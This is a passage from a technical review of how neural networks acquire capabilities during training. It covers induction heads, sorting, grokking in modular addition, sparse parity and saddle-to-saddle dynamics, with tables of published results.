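- Untrained attention spreads evenly and returns an average of the whole context. The correct label makes up a share of roughly 1/N of that average, so passing the average on is slightly better than giving no answer, and γ starts to grow.
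- Once γ is in place, the network benefits from looking for the matching item. The untrained first layer supplies only a faint record of which item goes with which label, again of the order of 1/N. The two faint signals multiply, so β grows at a rate of about 1/N².
- With γ and β both in place, the gradient for α is strong, and previous-token attention forms quickly.

Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the time until γ emerges but roughly quadruples the time until the whole mechanism works, so γ's lead time grows with context length. The growth of γ also reduces the loss a little, which makes it partly visible from outside, like the 50% plateau in the image task. Previous-token attention is the last part to form in this model, although it might seem the natural early sign because it comes first in the computation. This may be why supplying its attention pattern alone made so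 little difference in Singh and colleagues' experiments, although their network was less simplified.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports evidence against the idea that induction heads in a language model form abruptly because the right examples suddenly appear in the training data. The examples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads formed abruptly. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the window of the jump. This fits a slow build-up during the plateau better than a sudden change in the data.

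### What comes after copying

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, tracked copying as one of several skills. Their four-layer transformers received up to 200 facts such as "ab = c" and had to complete new ones. The letters stood for elements of small mathematical groups, such as the numbers from 0 to 4 under addition modulo 5. Each letter's meaning changed from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorise an addition table and had to work from the facts in the sequence.

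The network learned the skills in the same order in different runs. It first learned where the equals signs and commas go. Next it learned which letters belong to the same group. At about the same time, it reached roughly 50% accuracy on questions that include the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as 0 does in addition. It got about half of these right because the answer is always the other letter in the question, and the network had learned to favour both letters without telling them apart.

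The network learned to copy next, and the loss dropped sharply. It began to repeat facts it had already seen, and soon afterwards to answer "ba" with "c" after seeing "ab = c", which is wrong in groups where order matters. It then gradually got better at recognising the identity element and, at the same time, at eliminating letters that could not be the answer. Questions that required chaining several facts improved last, and the main network got only about 60% of them right.

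A single head did most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues took its activity from a sequence with a copyable answer and inserted it into one without a copyable answer, the probability of the copied letter rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. In the fully trained network, the same head also helps with identity questions by lowering the score of the identity letter. Later skills may have developed more gradually because they could reuse components that had already formed for copying.

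However, accuracy also rose abruptly on the full set of questions that copying cannot answer, even though it rose steadily on the separate tests for identity and elimination. How sudden the later learning looks depends on which questions the test combines. The tests mostly measure what the network can do, so they show the order in which it learned the skills, but not whether an internal change preceded each one.

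### Sorting comes before specialised heads

Sorting is like copying from context, except that the network has to find the next larger number instead of a match. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and no MLP on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The network received the unsorted list and a separator, then produced the sorted list one number at a time.

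The finished network sorts a list using an attention head that favours numbers slightly larger than the current one. If the list is 8, 3, 5 and the network has just written 3, the head attends more to 5 than to 8. It then copies the number it attends to most.

In the first hundred steps or so, the loss fell steeply and both heads began to copy numbers. The ranges they handled overlapped at first, but the heads later divided the numbers between them, so that one might handle the lowest and highest and the other the middle. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. The split coincided with a fall in the local learning coefficient (LLC), an estimate of how complex the network's solution is.

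When neighbouring numbers in the training lists were closer together, 2.2 apart on average instead of 4.7, the heads later changed to a different arrangement. One head copied numbers across the whole range, and the other lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to, which the researchers call copy-suppression. Copy-suppression made the network slightly more confident in its answers. Removing the suppressing head raised the loss a little but left accuracy unchanged.

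Urdshals and Urdshals don't give an accuracy figure for the moment when the heads specialise, but the stages they describe show that the network learned to sort first. In a version trained without weight decay, the network had learned to sort by step 133, and the heads divided up the numbers at least 1,800 steps later, between steps 1,985 and 10,066. The loss continued to fall during specialisation, so the new arrangement improved the network's predictions. But it refined a skill the network already had, so it could not have served as an early sign of sorting.

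How heads specialise also depends on the data, even when the task is always sorting, so no single arrangement of heads marks the ability to sort. In one set of experiments, the average gap between neighbouring numbers stayed at about 5 and only the variance of the gaps changed. When the variance was below about 7, one head did nearly all the sorting. Copy-suppression developed between 7.6 and 10.5, and vocabulary-splitting developed from 10.8 upwards.

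The order was different in a network without layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the hidden states. The heads' matrices became much simpler between steps 71 and 348, as measured by the sum of their ranks, but the network was only about 20% accurate. More useful patterns began to appear between steps 18,298 and 27,194. Vocabulary-splitting followed as the loss fell sharply, so here the heads specialised while the network was still learning to sort, though it never reached full accuracy.

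The early simplification was the first network's earliest internal change, about 18,000 steps before the useful patterns, but it may have been an obstacle to learning the task rather than a precursor. When Urdshals and Urdshals also removed weight decay, the network skipped the simplification and could sort by step 391. They suspect that weight decay had pushed the first network towards simple patterns instead of a working solution.

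## Modular arithmetic: a circuit that grows before test accuracy rises

Every answer in modular addition depends on both numbers, so the difficulty lies in the calculation rather than in finding the right inputs. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained transformer performs this calculation. They then measured how much of the finished circuit, the part of the network that carries out the calculation, was present at earlier checkpoints. The circuit started to grow about 8,000 steps before the test loss dropped.

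### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding a number means turning by that number's angle, and because a full turn returns to the start, sums that differ by p land on the same point. The network uses several such circles at once, each with its own frequency k. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so a higher frequency puts neighbouring numbers further apart.

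The computation runs as follows:

- The embedding of each number contains the cosine and sine of its angle.
- Attention and the MLP combine the two numbers, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
- The output weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, and only the correct answer meets that condition.

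For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With k = 1, each number is 51.4° further around the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. These angles add up to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The table shows the scores for every possible answer at each of the three frequencies.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
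|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Other frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so the wrong answers' scores largely cancel when the network adds them up, while the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. This matters more with a larger modulus. With p = 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, and the network would need very large weights to separate it from the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5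 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The network also needs many neurons, the individual units of the MLP. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that each neuron in a two-layer network produces unwanted waves along with the correct one. The unwanted waves depend on the neuron's phase, the angle at which its wave starts. When the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, most of the unwanted waves cancel. In a simplified version of the network, the only false peaks left are at 2a and 2b, and they are half as high as the correct peak.

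Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. They also found that a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity in 433 of the 512 neurons.

### Restricted and excluded loss

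These removal tests also work on earlier checkpoints, and Nanda and colleagues turned them into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it shows how well the circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing those five frequencies, and it measures how well the network would do on those examples without the circuit. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them.

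The network trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113, and each step used the whole training set. Training went through three phases before the network settled.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
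| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's answers on the training examples stay the same, but the way it computes them changes. Excluded loss rises because the network relies increasingly on the key frequencies. Test loss stays high because the memorised part of the network, which has no right answers for unseen pairs, still affects the scores for those pairs. Test loss drops suddenly when weight decay removes most of the memorised part.

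Circuit formation begins 8,000 steps before test loss starts to drop, a lead time that spans the entire plateau. An alarm set at a threshold would go off later. Other internal quantities gave less warning. The embedding and output weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during clean-up, at the same time as the jump in test accuracy. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during clean-up, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases.

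### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

A network that has memorised its training set can improve little on those examples, so it is not obvious why it would develop a second mechanism. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger output scores than the memorising circuit does with weights of the same norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

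Even when every training answer is correct, larger scores make the network more confident and reduce the loss a little further. Weight decay counters this by shrinking the weights. The general circuit reduces the loss more than the memorising circuit does for the same weight norm, so training strengthens it while the memorising circuit fades. Test accuracy rises late because the general circuit is slower to learn.

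Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, one general and one memorising, whose strengths changed during training. Grokking appeared when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorising one. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

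The theory also predicts that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because a memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, whereas a general circuit already gives the right answer. At some critical size, the two circuits should be equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise, and others on so much data that the general circuit produced nearly all of the output. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to get the same scores, and the general ones did not.

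The theory also predicts that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a much smaller set. Varma and colleagues found this reversal, which they call ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero once the new training set was below a certain size, and that size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Another prediction is that a network trained on a set near the critical size could end up with a mixture of both circuits. In 200 runs, at least six settled at intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. Few theories of grokking have predicted new behaviour, so these results strongly support the role of efficiency.

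Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit develops more slowly and why grokking takes so much longer with less data. Their theory also relies on weight decay, although networks can grok without it, as one did in Power and colleagues' million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

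### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to predict how long the delay will be. They assume that the network first reaches a memorising solution with large weights, and that weight decay then shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction per step until they are small enough for the general solution. Up to a constant factor, the law is

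T_grok − T_mem = (1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy, respectively, first exceed 99%. V is the squared norm of the weights, measured at memorisation and after grokking, and γ is the rate at which V shrinks. The logarithm appears because a quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage each step takes as long to fall from 4,000 to 2,000 as from 2,000 to 1,000. The rate γ should increase with the learning rate and the weight decay, so raising either should shorten the delay.

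The general pattern matches across 293 runs, mostly on modular addition. A straight-line fit against 1/(weight decay) explains 97% of the variation in grokking time, and a fit against 1/(learning rate) explains 92%. For seven values of p, the correlation between predicted and measured delays is 0.91. The table shows averages for four of those values.

| Modulus p | V at memorisation | V after grokking | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
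|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 89 | 4,653 | 277 | 1,416 | 1,328 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

The law predicts the order of the delays correctly but underestimates how much they differ. The measured delay varies by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted delay by only 1.7. The predictions in the table also match a rate of 0.2% per step, which is how fast weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at these settings. Truong and colleagues measured a rate of about 0.145%, which would make the predicted delay too long at every value of p. The error is larger when the learning rate changes. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make grokking take about ten times as long if the norms stay the same, but the average time rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000.

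The formula can also use the norm at memorisation, and its decline over the next 100 steps or so, to forecast the delay before grokking. An advantage of this method is that it requires no knowledge of frequencies or circuits. Over 60 runs, the forecast was off by 34.6% on average and was too long in 57. However, the actual delays had a standard deviation of only about 19% of their average, so always guessing the average would probably have worked better. All 60 runs grokked, so the test could not measure false alarms.

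### Whether the weights have to shrink

In a follow-up experiment in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained a small MLP normally on addition modulo 59. It grokked when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training but, from some point after memorisation, rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

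| Norm, relative to its value at normal grokking | Median step at which the network grokked |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm, so the delay can't simply be the time the weights take to shrink to a required size. But over most of this range the delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm in the first column. If training had been limited to 20,000 steps, the runs at 1.30 would have seemed unable to generalise. Rescaling the weights once, without continuing to hold the norm fixed, changed the grokking time by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon drifted back.

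The effect also depends on the architecture. In a transformer with layer normalisation, the scale of most weights does not affect the output, and holding any one group of weights at a higher norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Removing layer normalisation brought back the exponential delay, which was about twice as steep as in the MLP.

He and colleagues provide separate evidence that generalisation can begin before the norm falls. They trained a two-layer network on 75% of the addition table modulo 23. After memorisation, test loss dropped sharply while the total norm was still growing. Within each neuron, one frequency became stronger while weight decay removed the others. Weight decay became the dominant influence only after about step 10,000, when it slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%.

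These results fit circuit efficiency better than a countdown set by the total norm. Weight can move from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one while the total norm stays the same or even grows. This would also explain why the total norm is an unreliable precursor. It fell well before the jump in Nanda and colleagues' network, but was still rising during the first improvement in He and colleagues' network.

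### Other ways to remove or prevent the delay

Changes to the architecture can nearly eliminate the delay without weight decay. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, forced every hidden state in a transformer to have length 1 and put a fixed limit on the output scores. The network could store information only in the directions of its vectors, which suits a task it can solve with angles. On addition modulo 113, the network grokked after about 2,100 passes through the training data instead of 54,160.

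Yildirim also removed the delay by making attention uniform, so that the network could not learn to weight one input more than another. In Gopalani and Hu's moving-window task, by contrast, slow learning of attention caused the plateau. Modular addition always uses both inputs equally, so learned attention is unnecessary and may make it easier to memorise particular pairs. The limit on vector length gave no speed-up on combining permutations of five objects, where order matters. Its benefit on addition therefore probably comes from matching the structure of that task, and it may not remove plateaus in general.

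The choice of training examples also matters, even when their number is fixed. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. It grokked when the half was random, but not in any of ten runs when they always put a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. A random half includes at least one sum from about three quarters of these pairs, while the symmetric half includes only half of the pairs. So the critical size that Varma and colleagues describe must depend on how informative the examples are about the task, as well as on how many there are.

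Tian and colleagues explain this result in terms of low-loss regions, the sets of weights that give a low loss on particular data. In their account, grokking happens when the region for the training data only partly overlaps the region for the test data and the network reaches the overlap late. With more data, the two regions match more closely and the delay disappears. This is compatible with circuit efficiency, which could explain why the weights keep changing after the network has memorised the training set. The geometric account alone does not predict how long the delay will last.

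### Structure at the moment of memorisation

In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the key frequencies played almost no part until memorisation was complete. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that a simpler network may already contain much of the solution by then. It was an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. Swaroop trained it on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, from 15 random starts.

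In the trained network, each useful neuron's input weights formed a near-square wave, flipping between a positive and a negative value as the input number increased. The transformers had smooth sine and cosine waves instead. The phase of a neuron's output weights still equaled the sum of the phases of its two sets of input weights, as addition by rotation requires.

Swaroop then looked for this pattern in the checkpoint where training accuracy first reached 99%. For each neuron, the procedure keeps only the strongest frequency and the phases, then uses them to build a new neuron with ideal square waves for the inputs and ideal cosine waves for the outputs. Swaroop also applied the procedure to networks trained with 30% of their labels replaced by wrong ones.

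| Checkpoint | Wrong labels | Accuracy of the network on unseen pairs | Accuracy after replacement with ideal waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | None | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Memorisation | 30% | 0.1% | 67.6% |
| End of training | None | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| End of training | 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Applying the same procedure to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97, the same as guessing, so the ideal waves alone don't produce the correct answers. The memorised network must already have contained useful frequencies and phases. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

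Much of that sharpening comes from the replacement itself, though. It makes all the waves equally strong and sets the network's biases to zero. Biases are constants added to the neurons' inputs. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the network had learned, accuracy at the point of memorisation was 37% to 63% across the levels of wrong labels, compared with 68% to 85% for the ideal version. This may partly explain the difference from the results of Nanda and colleagues. Restricted loss measures the key frequencies at the strength they have in the network, whereas Swaroop's method raises even a faint wave to full strength.

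Truong and colleagues also found early structure in a transformer. Before grokking, only about 12% of the energy in its outputs lay outside the frequencies it would eventually use, compared with an expected 78 to 92% for a random lookup table. But they measured this every 500 steps in runs that grokked by about step 1,800, so some of this structure may have formed shortly before test accuracy jumped.

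Early structure can give false warnings, which is a serious weakness. The networks with 30% wrong labels never generalised, but they had strong structure at memorisation and even stronger structure at the end of training. An alarm based on Swaroop's method could easily have gone off in all of those runs.

### Measures built from the finished circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Calculating restricted loss at step 3,000, for example, requires knowing which five frequencies the network will eventually use, and Nanda and colleagues learned this from the end of the run. The frequencies also depend on the random initialization, so those found in one run can't be reused for the next.

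Part of that choice may be predictable. For a simplified network, He and colleagues proved that each neuron ends up with the frequency whose initial weights are largest and whose phases are best aligned. An observer could in principle identify that frequency at step 0, but only by describing the weights in terms of frequencies. Most theories of modular addition also start from that description, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) starts from the statistics of the training data and traces how they lead gradient descent to particular frequencies.

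A measure of how concentrated the weights are on any few frequencies would not need a list of specific frequencies. It can still mislead, as Tian and colleagues found in the runs with the symmetric split. Some frequencies became stronger than others, which suggested slight progress even though test accuracy never rose. The concentration was much weaker than in a network that had grokked, but an observer would need examples of both outcomes to set a threshold.

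A measure designed for one version of the algorithm can also miss another. When Swaroop replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the networks reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs. But their phases followed the addition rule only up to half a turn, and the method that had worked well on ReLU networks recovered only about 1% accuracy, even from the fully trained network.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work. They also could not tell in advance how far the circuit had to develop before test accuracy would jump. Restricted and excluded loss show that a long, flat test curve can hide steady progress, but someone who had never seen a finished network could not have used them to predict when the plateau would end.

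## Why a flat curve can hide steady progress

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the circuit for modular addition grew for thousands of steps before test loss changed. In simpler settings, researchers can derive such a delay from equations. The two clearest cases are sparse parity, where a network must find the few bits that matter, and a chain of weights whose product must reach a target value.

### A small pull on the relevant bits

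If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the answer to a sparse parity problem is the product of the k relevant bits. Finding only some of these bits doesn't improve accuracy, but Barak and colleagues show that the gradient still contains information about which bits matter.

Take a single ReLU neuron whose input weights all start at 1. It is on when more bits are +1 than −1. On average, the pull of gradient descent on the weight for bit i is proportional to

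E[y · xᵢ · on(x)]

where xᵢ is the bit, on(x) is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and E is the average over all inputs. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights feel a stronger pull. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

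With five bits, two of them relevant, the average pull is 3/16 on the relevant weights and −1/16 on the others. The pull weakens quickly as the problem grows. With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the pull on a relevant weight is only about 0.001 in size, while a single example pushes the weight by 1, −1 or 0. If the weights stayed at their starting values, the pull would take almost 400,000 examples to match the typical random error. But the pull has the same direction at every step and the random pushes partly cancel, so the relevant weights gradually grow relative to the others. This progress shows in the loss only once the relevant weights are larger than all the irrelevant ones.

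In this calculation, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1), where n is the number of bits. Barak and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the task from a particular kind of random start, with batches of about n^k examples. In experiments with up to 30 bits and k up to 4, fifteen network designs learned the task within about c · n^(αk) steps, where c and α are small constants. The growth became steeper for larger n.

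The networks did not behave like a random search through the possible sets of bits, although such a search could also take about n^k steps. A random search would sometimes finish much sooner than the median by chance, but none of a million training runs did. The finishing time depended mostly on the initial weights and varied little when only the training examples changed.

The progress measure that Barak and colleagues propose is the largest distance that any input weight has moved from its starting value:

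ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

Over t training steps, random pushes move a weight a distance that grows as √t, while a steady pull moves it in proportion to t. During the plateau, the rise in ρ was clearly different from random movement. Unlike restricted loss, ρ can be computed without knowing the finished solution. However, Barak and colleagues leave a more quantitative study of such measures to later work, so it is unclear how well ρ could forecast the jump.

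Finding the relevant bits may also require a more varied set of neurons than computing the answer from them. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) analyses an idealised two-layer learner. Once the k relevant bits out of n are known, about k neurons can compute the answer. Finding those bits from N fresh examples requires an effective width R such that N × R is about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. Effective width is roughly the number of different functions the neurons compute, so near-duplicate neurons add little to it. This may help explain why making networks much wider did not speed up learning in proportion in Barak and colleagues' experiments.

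### How long accuracy stays at chance

Barak and colleagues worked out exactly how training proceeds in a simplified network. The network splits the bits into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums together. When training takes very small steps along the average gradient, the irrelevant weights never change, and each relevant weight vᵢ grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights.

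For example, suppose there are four blocks of 100 bits and every weight starts at 1. Each relevant weight then follows dv/dt = v³. The loss in this model keeps falling as outputs grow, so v grows without limit within a finite time. The table shows how much of that time has passed when v reaches each value, and the approximate accuracy at that point.

| Relevant weight | Share of time passed | Accuracy |
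|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.00% |
| 2 | 75% | 50.03% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 10 | 99% | 61% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 92% |

The relevant weights grow fivefold before accuracy reaches 51%. Barak and colleagues prove that, when k is at least 3, the share of training time spent with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

The error does not always plateau on this task. It began to fall immediately in wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k.

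### A chain of multiplied weights

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. In the simplest case, each of L layers has a single weight, and the product of the weights has to reach a target s. The loss is half the squared difference between s and the product, so its gradient for one weight contains the product of all the others. If the weights start at the same value a, they stay equal, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

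da/dt = a^(L−1) (s − a^L)

At the start, the second factor is close to s, so the speed depends mainly on a^(L−1). With s = 1 and a = 0.1, the initial speed is about 0.1 for two layers, 0.01 for three and 0.001 for four. Integrating the equation gives the following times, in arbitrary units.

| Layers | Weight doubles to 0.2 | Product reaches 0.1 | Product reaches 0.5 | Time for product to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 |
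|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 48.6 | 49.7 | 1.8 |

With four layers instead of two, the product stays on a plateau below 0.1 for about 40 times as long, then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in slightly less time.

With four layers, the weight doubles about 12 units before the product reaches 0.5. When the weight has doubled, the product is only 0.0016 and the loss has fallen by 0.3%. The change is visible earlier in the weight because the output is a steep function of it. Nothing inside the model switches on at the start of this interval, and the same equation holds throughout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a jump in accuracy need not involve an abrupt change in any component, so the timing of the jump does not identify the components responsible.

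In this model, however, the weight contains no information that the output lacks. When the weight doubles, the product grows sixteenfold. That growth would be obvious on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale 0.0001 and 0.0016 both look like zero, so the weight seems to change first. In real training, random variation in the loss could hide such a small change, and an internal measurement might then be easier to read.

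The weight also grows faster over time. Its first doubling takes 31% of the time to the halfway point with two layers, but 75% with four. An alarm triggered when the weight doubles would therefore leave a smaller share of the plateau as warning in the four-layer chain.

The effect of depth depends on the starting values. In the table, every weight starts at 0.1, so a longer chain starts with a smaller product. If the product starts at 0.01 at every depth, the times to reach 0.5 are 2.3, 3.8 and 4.7, which differ much less than those in the table. For a fixed starting product, Saxe and colleagues found that the learning time approaches zero as depth goes to infinity. That result assumes infinitely small steps. Deeper networks need a lower learning rate to remain stable, and once Saxe and colleagues allowed for this, the delay levelled off as depth increased. They saw the same pattern in linear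 networks with 3 to 100 layers trained on handwritten digits. With standard random starting weights, however, learning time kept growing with depth, so comparisons between networks of different depths also need to account for the starting weights.

### Several features in turn

A larger linear network has to learn many such products, one for each feature. Here a feature is a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs, and s is the strength of that association. With two layers and a starting product u₀, a feature reaches half its final strength at time

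t = (1/2s) × ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

If u₀ is 0.01, this takes 2.3 units for a feature of strength 1 and 6.4 units for one of strength 0.25. The network learns strong features first, and when their strengths differ enough, the loss falls in steps.

Between two drops in loss, the network already uses the features it has learned as well as it can, and the weights for the next feature are still tiny. This puts the network near a saddle, where the gradient is close to zero even though the loss could fall further. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to one saddle after another, with a plateau near each and a drop in loss between them.

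Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe what happens during these plateaus in two-layer networks. Some neurons are dormant, with weights so small that they barely affect the output. The direction of a dormant neuron's weights changes relatively quickly, towards a feature that would reduce the remaining error, while their size grows slowly. The neuron can therefore be tuned to a feature well before its weights are large enough for the loss to drop. In principle, the directions of dormant neurons' weights could show which feature the network will learn next.

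Kunin and colleagues tested this theory on addition modulo 20, using an encoding of the numbers with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three frequencies one at a time, from strongest to weakest. According to the theory, the minimum wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum eight times longer. In the usual version of the task, all frequencies are equally strong, so strength cannot determine the order. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies the same theory to combining longer sequences of group elements.

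*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the idea to convolutional networks and simplified attention. In their theory, each stage typically adds one effective unit, which can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. In linear networks, the order comes from differences in feature strength. In simplified attention, it comes from small differences in the heads' initial weights, which training magnifies. For example, if two quantities both follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only 0.038.

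The theory predicts that adding attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the heads' starting values will be closer together. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, adding heads did shorten the plateaus, while adding neurons to linear networks made little difference. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network.

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) connects saddle-to-saddle learning with parity through a quantity called the leap, roughly the number of relevant inputs that a network has to find at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term makes the next input easier to find, while the parity x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3 because it has no easier term to start from. The paper conjectures that training time with n inputs grows approximately as n^max(leap, 2), and proves a version of this for some two-layer networks. With 50 inputs,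 training time would be on the order of 2,500 for the sum and 125,000 for the parity, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### From simple networks to transformers

Most of these results assume very small initial weights. Gopalani and Hu point out that saddle-to-saddle results for transformers also rely on restrictions such as diagonal attention, which prevents the attention matrices from mixing the coordinates of a token's vector. Standard transformers mix these coordinates and start from larger random weights. Zhang and colleagues say that networks with large random initial weights generally do not show saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Their analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

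Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, remove the assumption of linear layers for the first plateau. They study fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, in which the first r layers start with small weights of scale ε and the rest start at normal size. The length of the plateau depends on r as follows:

| Layers with small initial weights (r) | Plateau length grows as | Effect of reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 |
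|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | None |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | Twice as long |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 times as long |

The chain of multiplied weights follows the same pattern, but its total number of layers affects only the constants. A deep network with two small layers could therefore have a shorter first plateau than a shallower network with four small layers.

Rawal and DeWeese also show that, in a network with a single output, several features can leave the first saddle together, so one drop in the loss can mean that the network has learned more than one feature. Their theory requires some correlation between individual inputs and the answer, so it doesn't cover parity, which has none.

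*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In layer 16, for example, it is at least twice as large. If one singular value increasingly dominates a weight matrix during training, that might therefore be a sign that the network is leaving its first plateau.

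These newer results do not cover standard attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads as possible but not yet fully established in realistic transformers. It is therefore uncertain whether the attention plateau that Gopalani and Hu observed has the same cause.

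## Dimension of representations: collapse, recovery and what probes can read

Researchers can measure the progress of attention or of a circuit only if they already know the solution. The number of directions that a network's hidden states use is a more general measure, because computing it requires only example inputs. Billa's rate of 100% on hard tasks is based on this internal signal.

The study has several versions, and their differences affect that rate. An earlier version, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026), used five networks with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. The current version, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, adds a sixth, larger network.

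### Eight tasks in one network

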